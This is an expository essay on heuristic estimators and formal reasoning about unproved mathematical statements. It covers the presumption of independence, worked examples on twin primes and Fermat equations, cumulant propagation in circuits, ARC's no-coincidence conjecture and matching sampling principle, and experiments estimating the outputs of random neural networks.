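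Alison Pease and colleagues turned Lakatos's account into a dialogue game in 2017. According to *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018), they combined Dung's frameworks with a theory of the inner structure of arguments, and wrote formal rules for turns and possible moves. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) lists some of the moves, including raising a counterexample, barring a monster and excluding exceptions one by one. The game shows that a program can follow this kind of discussion. It does not give a credence in the conjecture, and some of its moves change the conjecture itself, as when someone restricts Euler's formula to solids without holes.

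The idea of attacking a step rather than a conclusion also works well for unproved statements. The objection that Fermat numbers have no small divisors weakens one argument that there are no more Fermat primes, without implying that there are more. A reply to the objection can restore that argument, and a network records both the objection and the reply.

Balancing support against attack works badly for conjectures. Suppose a conjecture has a base score of 0.5 and is supported by a heuristic argument of strength 0.9, and somebody then finds and checks a counterexample, which has strength 1. DF-QuAD lowers the conjecture's strength only to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, when it should be 0 however good the heuristic argument was. Making the counterexample attack the heuristic argument too would fix this, as would an acceptance condition such as "the heuristic argument holds and there is no counterexample".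 Either way, someone has to add the fact that one counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, because the weights do not contain it.

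## Heuristic estimators: a best guess from a set of arguments

In a weighted network, someone has to choose the initial weights, and the calculation does not use the mathematics inside each argument. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for an algorithm that computes its estimates from that mathematics.

A *heuristic estimator* takes a sentence and a set of arguments, and always returns a probability. A proof checker, by comparison, takes a sentence and a supposed proof, and returns "proved", "refuted" or no verdict. The estimator starts with a default probability and revises it as arguments come in. One valid proof is enough for a proof checker, but an estimator needs a set of arguments because they are defeasible. If Alice has a reason to believe a sentence and Bob has a reason to doubt it, the estimate should reflect both.

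An estimator can also handle quantities, such as the number of primes below a million. E(X; π₁, …, πₙ) is its best guess at a quantity X, given the arguments π₁ to πₙ. If X is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, this best guess is the probability of the sentence.

Christiano and colleagues describe what a heuristic estimator should do and test some simple candidates. They do not have one that works in general, and they leave finding one as an open problem.

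### Twin primes

Heuristic estimators mainly use the *presumption of independence*. If we have probabilities for A and for B but know nothing about how the two are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the probability of "A and B". We drop the assumption of independence if a later argument shows a connection.

Take the question of how many numbers x up to N begin a pair of twin primes, x and x + 2.

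1. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. The same goes for x + 2.
2. Nobody can calculate exactly how often both are prime, so we presume independence and multiply, which gives 1/(ln N)².
3. There are N numbers to consider, so we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs.

This figure grows without limit as N increases. If we also treat the pairs as independent, there are infinitely many with probability 1, so the estimator should give the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

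But x and x + 2 are connected. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. To correct for a prime p, we compare how often p divides neither number with how often this would happen under independence:

| Prime | Actual share | Under independence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | × 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | × 3/4 |
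| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | × 15/16 |

The later factors approach 1, and the product of all the factors is about 1.32. This correction raises the estimate by about 30% and leaves the probability of the conjecture at 1. Ford (2020), in *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc*, gives the general formula, which comes from a conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood.

Small numbers are prime more often than large ones, so adding up 1/(ln x)² for each x gives a better estimate than using the same chance throughout. Up to 100 million, this sum is about 333,500. Multiplying it by the correction factor of 1.32 gives about 440,400, very close to the true count of 440,312 twin prime pairs.

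With x + 1 in place of x + 2, the first argument gives the same estimate of N/(ln N)² and the same probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs. A single further argument reduces that probability to 0. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the correction for p = 2 is now a factor of 0, and the only pair is 2 and 3.

### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an estimate can be wrong. One is *chance*. For example, the corrected formula predicts about 1.6 pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. If the pairs are independent, such an interval would contain four or more about 7% of the time, so the difference is no reason to suspect a mistake.

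The other is *defeasibility*, the possibility that someone will find a connection that changes the calculation. The estimator's probabilities cover only chance, so it can give probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 and later withdraw it. Bayes' rule would not allow this, because it leaves a credence of 1 unchanged. An estimator instead redoes the calculation with the new argument included.

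Nobody should therefore bet at the estimator's odds without allowing for arguments not yet found. Christiano and colleagues consider having the estimator make this allowance itself, but they don't say how large it should be.

Their discussion of Fermat's last theorem shows how much estimates can move. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, but the heuristic argument is much simpler. It treats "being a sum of two n-th powers" and "being an n-th power" as independent properties of a number. For n = 4, this gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Further arguments then change the figure:

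- Checking a = 6 (with b no larger than a) turns up no solution. This removes about half a percentage point and leaves 2.3%.
- Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so we should count only solutions without a common factor. The estimate falls to 1.4%.
- Both kinds of number are more common at the lower end of the range where they could coincide, which raises the estimate to 1.7%.
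- A fourth power always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 2.2%.

Checking a modest number of further cases makes the estimator 99.99% confident that there is no solution.

For n = 3, the same method gives probability 1 that there is a solution. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but a search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Christiano and colleagues report that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The probability of a solution then drops from 1 to 0. Unlike the remark about even numbers, this decisive argument is hard to find.

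The heuristic did better on the equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. It predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, whereas Euler conjectured in 1769 that there are none. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample has d = 422,481.

### Random models of the primes

Christiano and colleagues credit the presumption of independence to the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in 2012 as a "basic heuristic" for treating mathematical facts as random events. He added an "advanced heuristic" for events with a known connection, which is to treat them as independent after accounting for that connection. To use either heuristic, the mathematician has to judge whether there is an obvious connection.

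The closest thing to a formal version is a random model. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed replacing the primes with a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The heuristic is that a statement very likely to hold for the random set probably holds for the primes. The model predicts infinitely many twin primes, but it also wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, because it doesn't account for divisibility.

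Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large Prime Gaps and Probabilistic Models*, propose a model that fixes this. Crossing out the larger multiples of 2, then of 3, then of 5, and so on, leaves the primes. In the model, each of these patterns starts at a random point. For 2, this crosses out either all the even numbers or all the odd ones, so two consecutive numbers never both survive. The same procedure also gives the 1.32 for twin primes.

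Cramér's model has other known failures, including one that Helmut Maier found in 1985. But Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, reports that a version with Hardy and Littlewood's corrections works well for twin primes. Computations suggest that this version fits twin primes better than it fits the primes.

Christiano and colleagues object that each such model covers a narrow range of questions, that mathematicians decide informally when to apply it, and that no rule determines which corrections to allow. If we were free to prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, we could support almost any conclusion.

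They still think presumed independence applies widely. They sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. Cramér's model alone covers about 30%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because without a formal standard nobody can check how easily they could have found equally convincing arguments for false statements.

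### Combining two arguments

An estimator also has to merge arguments that give different answers. One example in the paper is a network of towns joined by one-way roads, each with a positive weight. A tour visits every town once and returns to the start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its roads. The task is to estimate the total weight of all tours, which is very hard to calculate exactly.

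The simplest estimate multiplies the number of tours by the weight of a typical tour, based on the average road. A tour leaves each town exactly once, so one argument improves on this estimate by averaging the outgoing roads town by town. A tour also enters each town exactly once, so another argument does the same for incoming roads.

Suppose the simplest estimate is 100, the outgoing roads give 150 and the incoming roads give 80. The two arguments then multiply the simplest estimate by 1.5 and 0.8. If we presume that these corrections are independent, the combined estimate is 100 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 120. This resembles adding two weights of evidence, and it has the same weakness, because the arguments may not be independent.

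In networks where a few roads have most of the weight, Christiano and colleagues found that the combined estimate was much worse than the original one. This happens because the two conditions, exactly one road out of each town and exactly one road into each town, tend to fail together. If roads are drawn at random in proportion to their weights and a heavy road comes up twice, neither condition can hold. Treating the conditions as independent only among draws without repeats, as Tao's advanced heuristic recommends, typically gave better results than either argument alone.

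### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. In each formula, the other arguments π₁, …, πₙ can be anything unless stated otherwise.

1. *Constants.* For any constant c, E(c; π₁, …, πₙ) = c.
2. *Linearity.* For any quantities X and Y and constants a and b, E(aX + bY; π₁, …, πₙ) = a E(X; π₁, …, πₙ) + b E(Y; π₁, …, πₙ).
3. *Respect for proofs.* If there is a proof that X ≥ 0, there is a corresponding argument π\* such that E(X; π\*, π₁, …, πₙ) ≥ 0.
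4. *Irrelevant arguments.* If π\* has no bearing on X, then E(X; π\*, π₁, …, πₙ) = E(X; π₁, …, πₙ).
5. *Repetition and order.* Repeating or rearranging the arguments does not change the estimate.
6. *Presumption of independence.* If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then E(XY; π₁, …, πₙ) = E(X; π₁, …, πₙ) × E(Y; π₁, …, πₙ).

If an estimator is linear and respects proofs, a proof that X = Y makes its estimates of X and Y equal, because the proof shows both that X − Y ≥ 0 and that Y − X ≥ 0.

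These properties can fail for a simple estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds on X and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. A good estimator should give 1/2 for each and 1/4 for AB. The midpoint estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four quantities always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2, so linearity fails.

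In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) reports that, for circuits, an algorithm based on linear programming can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, but with many drawbacks.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, since they depend on when an argument is relevant and when it gives a reason to see a connection. Deciding this is much of the difficulty, because the other properties would not stop an estimator from accepting a bad argument for the twin prime conjecture.

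A seventh property seems natural but is missing from the list. *Monotonic improvement* would require every new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, or at least no further away:

|E(X; π\*, π₁, …, πₙ) − X| ≤ |E(X; π₁, …, πₙ) − X|.

Christiano and colleagues explain why even an ideal estimator would violate it. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no reason to favor either value. The estimate of A + B + C is 0. Then someone proves that A = 1, and the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the correct proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

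Such a proof still helps on average. Over all eight combinations of values, proving A's value reduces the average error from 1.5 to 1.

### Estimating the output of a circuit

Christiano and colleagues propose circuits as a simple setting for testing estimators. A *boolean circuit* takes input bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The goal is to estimate how often the final output is 1 when the input bits are random.

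With n input bits there are 2ⁿ cases, too many to check if n is large. The simplest estimator works through the gates in order and presumes that the two inputs of each gate are independent. If they are 1 with probabilities p and q, it uses these rules:

- AND: pq
- OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)
- XOR: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The following circuit, with input bits z₁, z₂ and z₃, reproduces the figures in their example:

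| Gate | Inputs | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| G | z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| H | z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| J | F AND G | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| K | G AND H | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | J XOR K | 30/64 | 2/8 |

At the last gate, the estimator calculates 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true value is 0.25, because the output is 1 for only two of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every earlier estimate is correct. This one is too high because J and K both depend on G, so they tend to be 1 together, and XOR outputs 0 when they are.

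To correct it, we need the probability that J and K are both 1, since the output probability is 3/8 + 3/8 minus twice that probability. We can find it by adding one argument at a time.

1. J and K are both 1 exactly when F, G and H are all 1. If those three are independent, this has probability 3/4 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 9/32, and the output estimate falls from 30/64 to 12/64.
2. F and H share the input z₂, so both are 1 with probability 5/8, not 9/16. If G is independent of this, the output estimate falls further, to 8/64.
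3. When G is 1, z₁ and z₃ differ, so F and H can both be 1 only if z₂ is 1. J and K are therefore both 1 with probability 1/4, and the output estimate rises to 16/64, the true value.

All three arguments are valid, but the second doubles the error from 4/64 to 8/64. Monotonic improvement fails here too.

### Tracking correlations

To do this automatically, an estimator has to track how the values inside a circuit are related. Christiano and colleagues develop such a method for circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers, with inputs drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

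The method uses the *covariance* of two values, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. In the expression (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have means of 0 and 1, so presuming independence gives a mean of 0 × 1 = 0. But z₂ appears in both factors, so their covariance is 1 and the true mean is 0 + 1 = 1.

To carry covariances through further multiplications, the estimator needs the mean of a product of three values. It assumes by default that three values have no connection beyond those between pairs:

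E(XYZ) = E(X)E(Y)E(Z) + Cov(X, Y)E(Z) + Cov(X, Z)E(Y) + Cov(Y, Z)E(X).

If an argument shows a genuine three-way connection, the formula gains another term. The corresponding quantities for groups of any size are called *cumulants*, so Christiano and colleagues call the method *cumulant propagation*.

A large circuit has too many groups to track them all. In this method, an argument is a list of groups to track, and the estimator sets the cumulants of all other groups to 0. It combines several arguments by merging their lists, so repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change the estimate. Cumulant propagation satisfies all the properties on the list except respect for proofs.

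That failure is serious because it can make the estimator give a negative value for the mean of a square, which can never be negative. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the tracked covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. The covariance of X with Z is untracked, so the estimator sets it to 0. It then estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2.

With bits, the same kind of mistake produces a negative probability. Suppose a, b and c are each 1 half the time, a and b disagree 5% of the time, and so do b and c. If nobody has tracked a with c, the default is that they disagree half the time. Among three bits, either no pairs disagree or exactly two do, so the probability that b differs from both a and c is

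[P(a ≠ b) + P(b ≠ c) − P(a ≠ c)] / 2 = (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.2.

The estimator's figures give a probability of 1.2 that b matches at least one of a and c. Each figure looks reasonable alone, but no three bits can satisfy all of them. If a almost always matches b, and b almost always matches c, then a must usually match c.

Christiano and colleagues reject replacing negative estimates with 0 because doing so discards the information behind the estimate and can break linearity. In the example, the method gives 0.25 to a being the odd one out, 0.25 to c, −0.2 to b, and 0.7 to all three being equal. These estimates add up to 1, but changing −0.2 to 0 raises the total to 1.2.

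A better repair is to choose the *maximum entropy* distribution, the least informative one that fits the known figures. Here it makes b's disagreements with a and with c independent, so b differs from both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The estimator had wrongly assumed that a and c themselves were independent.

This works for pairs, but the calculation is slower. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to do it efficiently for larger groups. For example, knowing how each set of five out of six variables behaves together is enough to define a maximum-entropy guess for all six, but they know of no polynomial-time way to approximate it.

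### Arguments chosen to mislead

A valid argument can make an estimate worse by chance, so someone who chooses the arguments can make the estimate worse on purpose. Proofs chosen this way have a similar effect on a reasoner that conditions on them.

Suppose X is the sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 without any pattern. The default estimate is 0, and the true sum is usually within about 200 of that. An argument is a calculation of one term, whose value is then added to the estimate. Someone who calculates only the positive terms can push the estimate up to about 5,000.

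More arguments do not always fix this. Let X be the infinite sum of ±1/x^(2/3) for x = 1, 2, 3, …, again with patternless signs. If the signs were random, the sum would converge to a finite value with probability 1, typically about 2 in size. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. An opponent who chooses which terms to show next can therefore drive the estimate as high or as low as they like, however many terms the estimator has already seen.

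Christiano and colleagues also consider a debate in which one side wants a high estimate and the other a low one. The signs can be replaced with values of +2 for a third of the terms and −1 for the rest, which still average 0. The sides take turns revealing their largest remaining term. The side that wants a high estimate has fewer terms, but each of its moves changes the estimate by about 26% more than the reply does, so the estimate grows without limit even though X is finite. Known bounds on X don't guarantee convergence either, since an opponent can sometimes make the estimate swing between the bounds forever.

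They answer that an estimate is still a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. To handle cherry-picked arguments, a reasoner would need beliefs about who chose them and why. For instance, if it knew that someone had looked for the argument that raised an estimate most, it could learn from the absence of a stronger one. A heuristic estimator is designed not to consider how its arguments were chosen.

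They also hope that the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. Their main goal depends on this. If an informal argument for an estimate μ is convincing, they want it to have a formal version π such that

E(X; π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ

for *every* choice of further arguments π₁, …, πₙ. Their examples include the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶.

As stated, this requirement is too strong even for twin primes. Under their rule for sums, an estimator given the value of one term should adjust its estimate of the total by that value minus its earlier estimate of the term. Suppose an opponent lists all 440,312 pairs of twin primes below 100 million and calculates nothing else. Each pair had only a small estimated chance of being prime, so each adds almost 1 to the estimate, which doubles to about 880,000. The opponent could instead bring the estimate close to 0 by listing only numbers that do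 not begin a pair.

A limit on the length of arguments would avoid this. Below 2²⁵⁶, no list that anyone could write down would noticeably change the estimate.

### Comparison with logical induction

Christiano and colleagues see a clear difference between their proposal and logical induction, though Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, remarks that the one may remind readers of the other. Methods like logical induction learn to predict the next case from earlier cases. They would raise the probability of the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument from 1/(ln N)² only after such arguments had made good predictions.

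This describes the market correctly. Some of its traders do this kind of calculation, but they have to win many bets before they can move prices, whereas an estimator should respond to a good argument as soon as it receives one.

Trust based on a track record also covers fewer statements than their account suggests. The number of twin primes in a given range can be calculated, so a trader that uses the corrected formula can eventually collect its winnings. No such count settles the twin prime conjecture itself. A trader that has grown rich by betting on finite ranges may buy shares in the conjecture, but unless PA proves it, no theorem about logical inductors requires the price to approach the heuristic's answer.

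A logical inductor, however, can learn from failure. After several cases like a³ + b³ = c³, traders that presume independence in equations of that kind would lose money and have less influence on the market's prices. None of the six properties requires an estimator to do this. Christiano and colleagues compare their own position to the market's, because they are trying to formalize a way of reasoning that they have seen make good predictions.

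## Heuristic estimators compared with random sampling

The six properties that Christiano and colleagues listed in 2022 leave much about an estimator unspecified. Their research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has since looked for a stricter standard. It first asked that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, but could not turn this into a workable definition. Since 2025 it has asked that an estimator be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, which is easier to check.

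### Unpredictable errors

A Bayesian who expects to be more confident of a sentence tomorrow should already be more confident of it today. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* tries to extend this rule to estimators, and the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates it with square roots. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 could be anything from 0 to 9, so calculating it will move the estimate to between 86 and 95. The average of the ten possible new estimates is 90.5, the same as the current estimate.

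*Iterated estimation* is the general form of this rule. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it, then

E(E(Y; Π); Π′) = E(Y; Π′).

A companion property, *error orthogonality*, covers pairs of quantities. For any two parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π, it requires

E((Y − E(Y; Π)) × E(X; Π₁); Π₂) = 0.

An estimate of X that uses some of the arguments should not help predict the error in an estimate of Y that uses all of them. If it did, the estimate of Y should have taken it into account.

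An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation trivially, by detecting questions about its own future output and returning its present estimate. The two properties also give little guidance on ordinary questions, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code.

ARC therefore replaced the outer estimate with a real average over many quantities. Suppose each quantity has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimator that returns 3c₂ makes an error of 2c₁. This error averages 0 and is uncorrelated with the estimate, but the error times c₁ averages 2, which shows that the estimator leaves out c₁. An estimator is *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if its error times X averages 0. ARC wanted each useful predictor to have a short argument that would make the estimator accurate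 with respect to that predictor, whatever other arguments the estimator received.

Linear regression, the standard way to fit a weighted sum of predictors, meets this demand, but the right weights can be infeasible to compute. Take n quantities that jointly follow a bell curve, with means of 0 and known covariances. The mean of their product is a sum with one term for each way of dividing them into pairs. For four quantities it is

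Cov(1,2)Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)Cov(2,3),

and for 20 quantities it has 654,729,075 terms. An argument can calculate part of this sum, and some parts with a vast number of terms are easy to calculate. But the weights for combining two partial sums depend on how many terms they share. ARC proved that a fast general method for finding the weights would also solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete. Shared premises caused double counting in earlier methods, and here even measuring the overlap is too hard.

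Requiring accuracy can also rule out a sensible estimator. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. As with tours of the towns, one can estimate it from the average entry, the row totals or the column totals. One can then combine the three estimates by multiplying the corrections. ARC considers this combination reasonable, but it is not accurate over any natural distribution of tables.

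Regression over tables with random bell-curve entries gives a negative weight to the estimate from the average entry. For two-by-two tables, the weights are 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4. A table with a single 1 and three 0s gets an estimate of −0.05, although a table with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. ARC knows of no natural way to fix this within the definition. It rejected accuracy and left open how to state the principle of unpredictable errors.

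### Coincidences and their reasons

An estimator can do well only if good arguments exist for it to use. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. *A computational no coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) gives a real example. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians can explain why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

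Neyman's post turns Gowers's principle into a conjecture about *reversible circuits*, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. A simple count suggests that this should almost never happen:

1. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs.
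2. If C acts like a random shuffle of all strings of 3n bits, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. On average, 2ⁿ of them do.
3. If we presume independence, the chance that none of them does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, or about e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, so we expect 1,024 exceptions to P, and the chance of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

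The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is a polynomial-time program V that takes a reversible circuit and a string of advice, and either accepts or rejects, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, some advice string makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice serves as a reason for V to accept. Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Those first bits cannot affect how the output ends, so only 2ⁿ cases matter and the chance of P rises to 1/e, or about 37%. Advice that points this out should be enough to make V accept, even if the circuit turns out to lack P.

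If V could never accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists, which most computer scientists doubt. The 99% makes the conjecture much weaker.

ARC's first version of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input. That version was too easy because V could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Property P avoids this problem because finding an exception by trial takes about 2ⁿ attempts. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

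Neyman expects the standard axioms of set theory to be too weak to prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. The case for the conjecture therefore rests on the experience that surprising facts in mathematics tend to have explanations. The claim is also only that suitable advice exists. It gives no way to find the advice, and V returns a verdict instead of an estimate.

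### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a numerical standard. It considers a family of programs, such as neural networks with a fixed layout, each specified by a list of parameters θ. Each program takes a context c and an input x, and we want its average output over random x. Averaging its outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is now the variance of the outputs.

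According to the *matching sampling principle*, every such family has an estimator with the following property. For every θ there is some advice, at most a constant number of times as long as θ, with which the estimator meets three conditions for every N:

- Its running time is at most a constant times that of N runs of the program.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than the average of V/N.
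- It is *mechanistic*.

In ARC's first version, which had no contexts, the advice could simply contain the average output. Contexts are meant to prevent this, because with them there are far too many averages to list.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the estimator must never extrapolate from the cases it has examined to those it has not. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of estimating the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If we check 1,000 random numbers and 520 of them have this property, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator starts by giving each number a 50% chance, independently of the others. It counts the 1,000 known results, keeps 50% for all the rest, and returns about 50.000002%. It may check numbers picked at random,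 as long as it does not generalize from them.

This is the reverse of how a logical inductor learns, and it can produce badly wrong estimates. If some pattern gave most numbers an even count, the estimator would miss it, while sampling would detect it. ARC claims that in such a case some argument reveals the pattern, and that the estimator can use that argument as advice.

Another example shows why this might be enough to match sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple heuristic predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because several gates use the same inputs, the advice can include that fact. If instead only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations, the advice only needs to identify those bits. The estimator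 can then check every combination.

If the estimator had time to check only 512 cases, half of the total, it would count each of the others as 50%. Its expected squared error would be about a quarter of that from 512 random samples. Some problems allow only small gains like this, so ARC states the principle as matching sampling rather than beating it. ARC expects much larger gains where a program has a lot of structure.

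Because advice is useful only if it can be found, a second version of the principle has an explaining program that tracks the parameters during training and builds the advice in about the same time as the training takes. Both versions are hard to refute in general because "mechanistic" is vague, but one can test whether an estimator beats sampling in a particular case. ARC reports success with some random problems, including estimating the permanents of matrices whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

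### Wide random networks

The most detailed test so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. Each hidden layer takes n numbers, forms n weighted sums of them and applies a fixed function to each sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The number n is the network's *width*.

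Wu and colleagues draw every weight of a network independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n. They then try to estimate that particular network's average output when its inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over all possible networks is a different and much more familiar problem.

Their estimator extends the cumulant propagation of 2022 from circuits to these networks. It tracks connections among at most K values at a time, and runs no inputs through the network:

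1. Start with the inputs, whose means are 0, whose variances are 1 and whose other cumulants are all 0.
2. At each set of weighted sums, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. This step introduces no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials suited to a bell curve with the estimated mean and variance. Keep the first terms and use them to estimate the cumulants of the results.
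4. Repeat for every layer, then return the estimated means of the outputs.

With one hidden layer, a heuristic estimator can compute the means exactly. Each weighted sum follows a bell curve around 0, and ReLU turns a sum with standard deviation s into a value with mean s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. In deeper networks, later layers combine values that no longer follow a bell curve, so the higher cumulants matter.

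In a wide network, two different values in a layer usually have a small covariance, on the order of 1/√n, so the later terms of the series hardly matter. But a value's covariance with itself, which is its variance, does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the powers of each value separately. When K is odd, they also track one total from the next order up, such as the sum of all the variances when K = 1. Without these two corrections, the error stops falling as the width grows.

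A table of connections among K values has about nᴷ entries. When K is at least 3, a *factorized* version of the estimator stores the table in a form smaller by a factor of n, so it computes the same estimates about n times faster.

To measure the errors, Wu and colleagues found the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network. They compared the estimator with ordinary random sampling, and with a refined method that spreads its sample points more evenly. The refined method did 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. The factorized estimator's squared errors for ReLU networks of width 256, at the same number of arithmetic operations, compare with ordinary sampling as follows:

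| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once K reaches 4 |

For large widths, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimates worse.

Wu and colleagues also tested the estimator on rare events, using it to estimate how often a value in the last layer exceeds 3. With the same compute as 5,695 samples, its relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000. For such an event, 5,695 samples usually contain no instance, and a single instance would give an estimate 100 times too high. The estimator outperformed every method they compared it with until the probability fell to about 1 in 50 million.

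The proofs cover less than the experiments. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic estimator needs time of the same order, n²/ε², and that the factorized one needs only n/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/n². Both results concern the average over random weights, with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows without limit. They also require the function in each layer to be a polynomial, which ReLU is not. Wu and colleagues think the proofs would extend to other functions, but so far the advantage for ReLU has been shown only in experiments.

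The comparison also measures arithmetic operations, not running time. The counts leave out some redundant work that the current program still does, and minor steps take up most of its running time. Wu and colleagues expect a better implementation to fix this.

### Deep, narrow and trained networks

Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 4, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 16. The question is also open for narrow networks, where the width stays fixed while the target error shrinks. The Alignment Research Center has started a public contest to improve on its estimators for random networks.

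Trained networks are harder to handle because training makes the weights depend on one another. High-order cumulants, which the estimator ignores, may then be large. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. The estimator also needs no advice for random networks, so the experiments do not test the part of the principle that concerns explanations.

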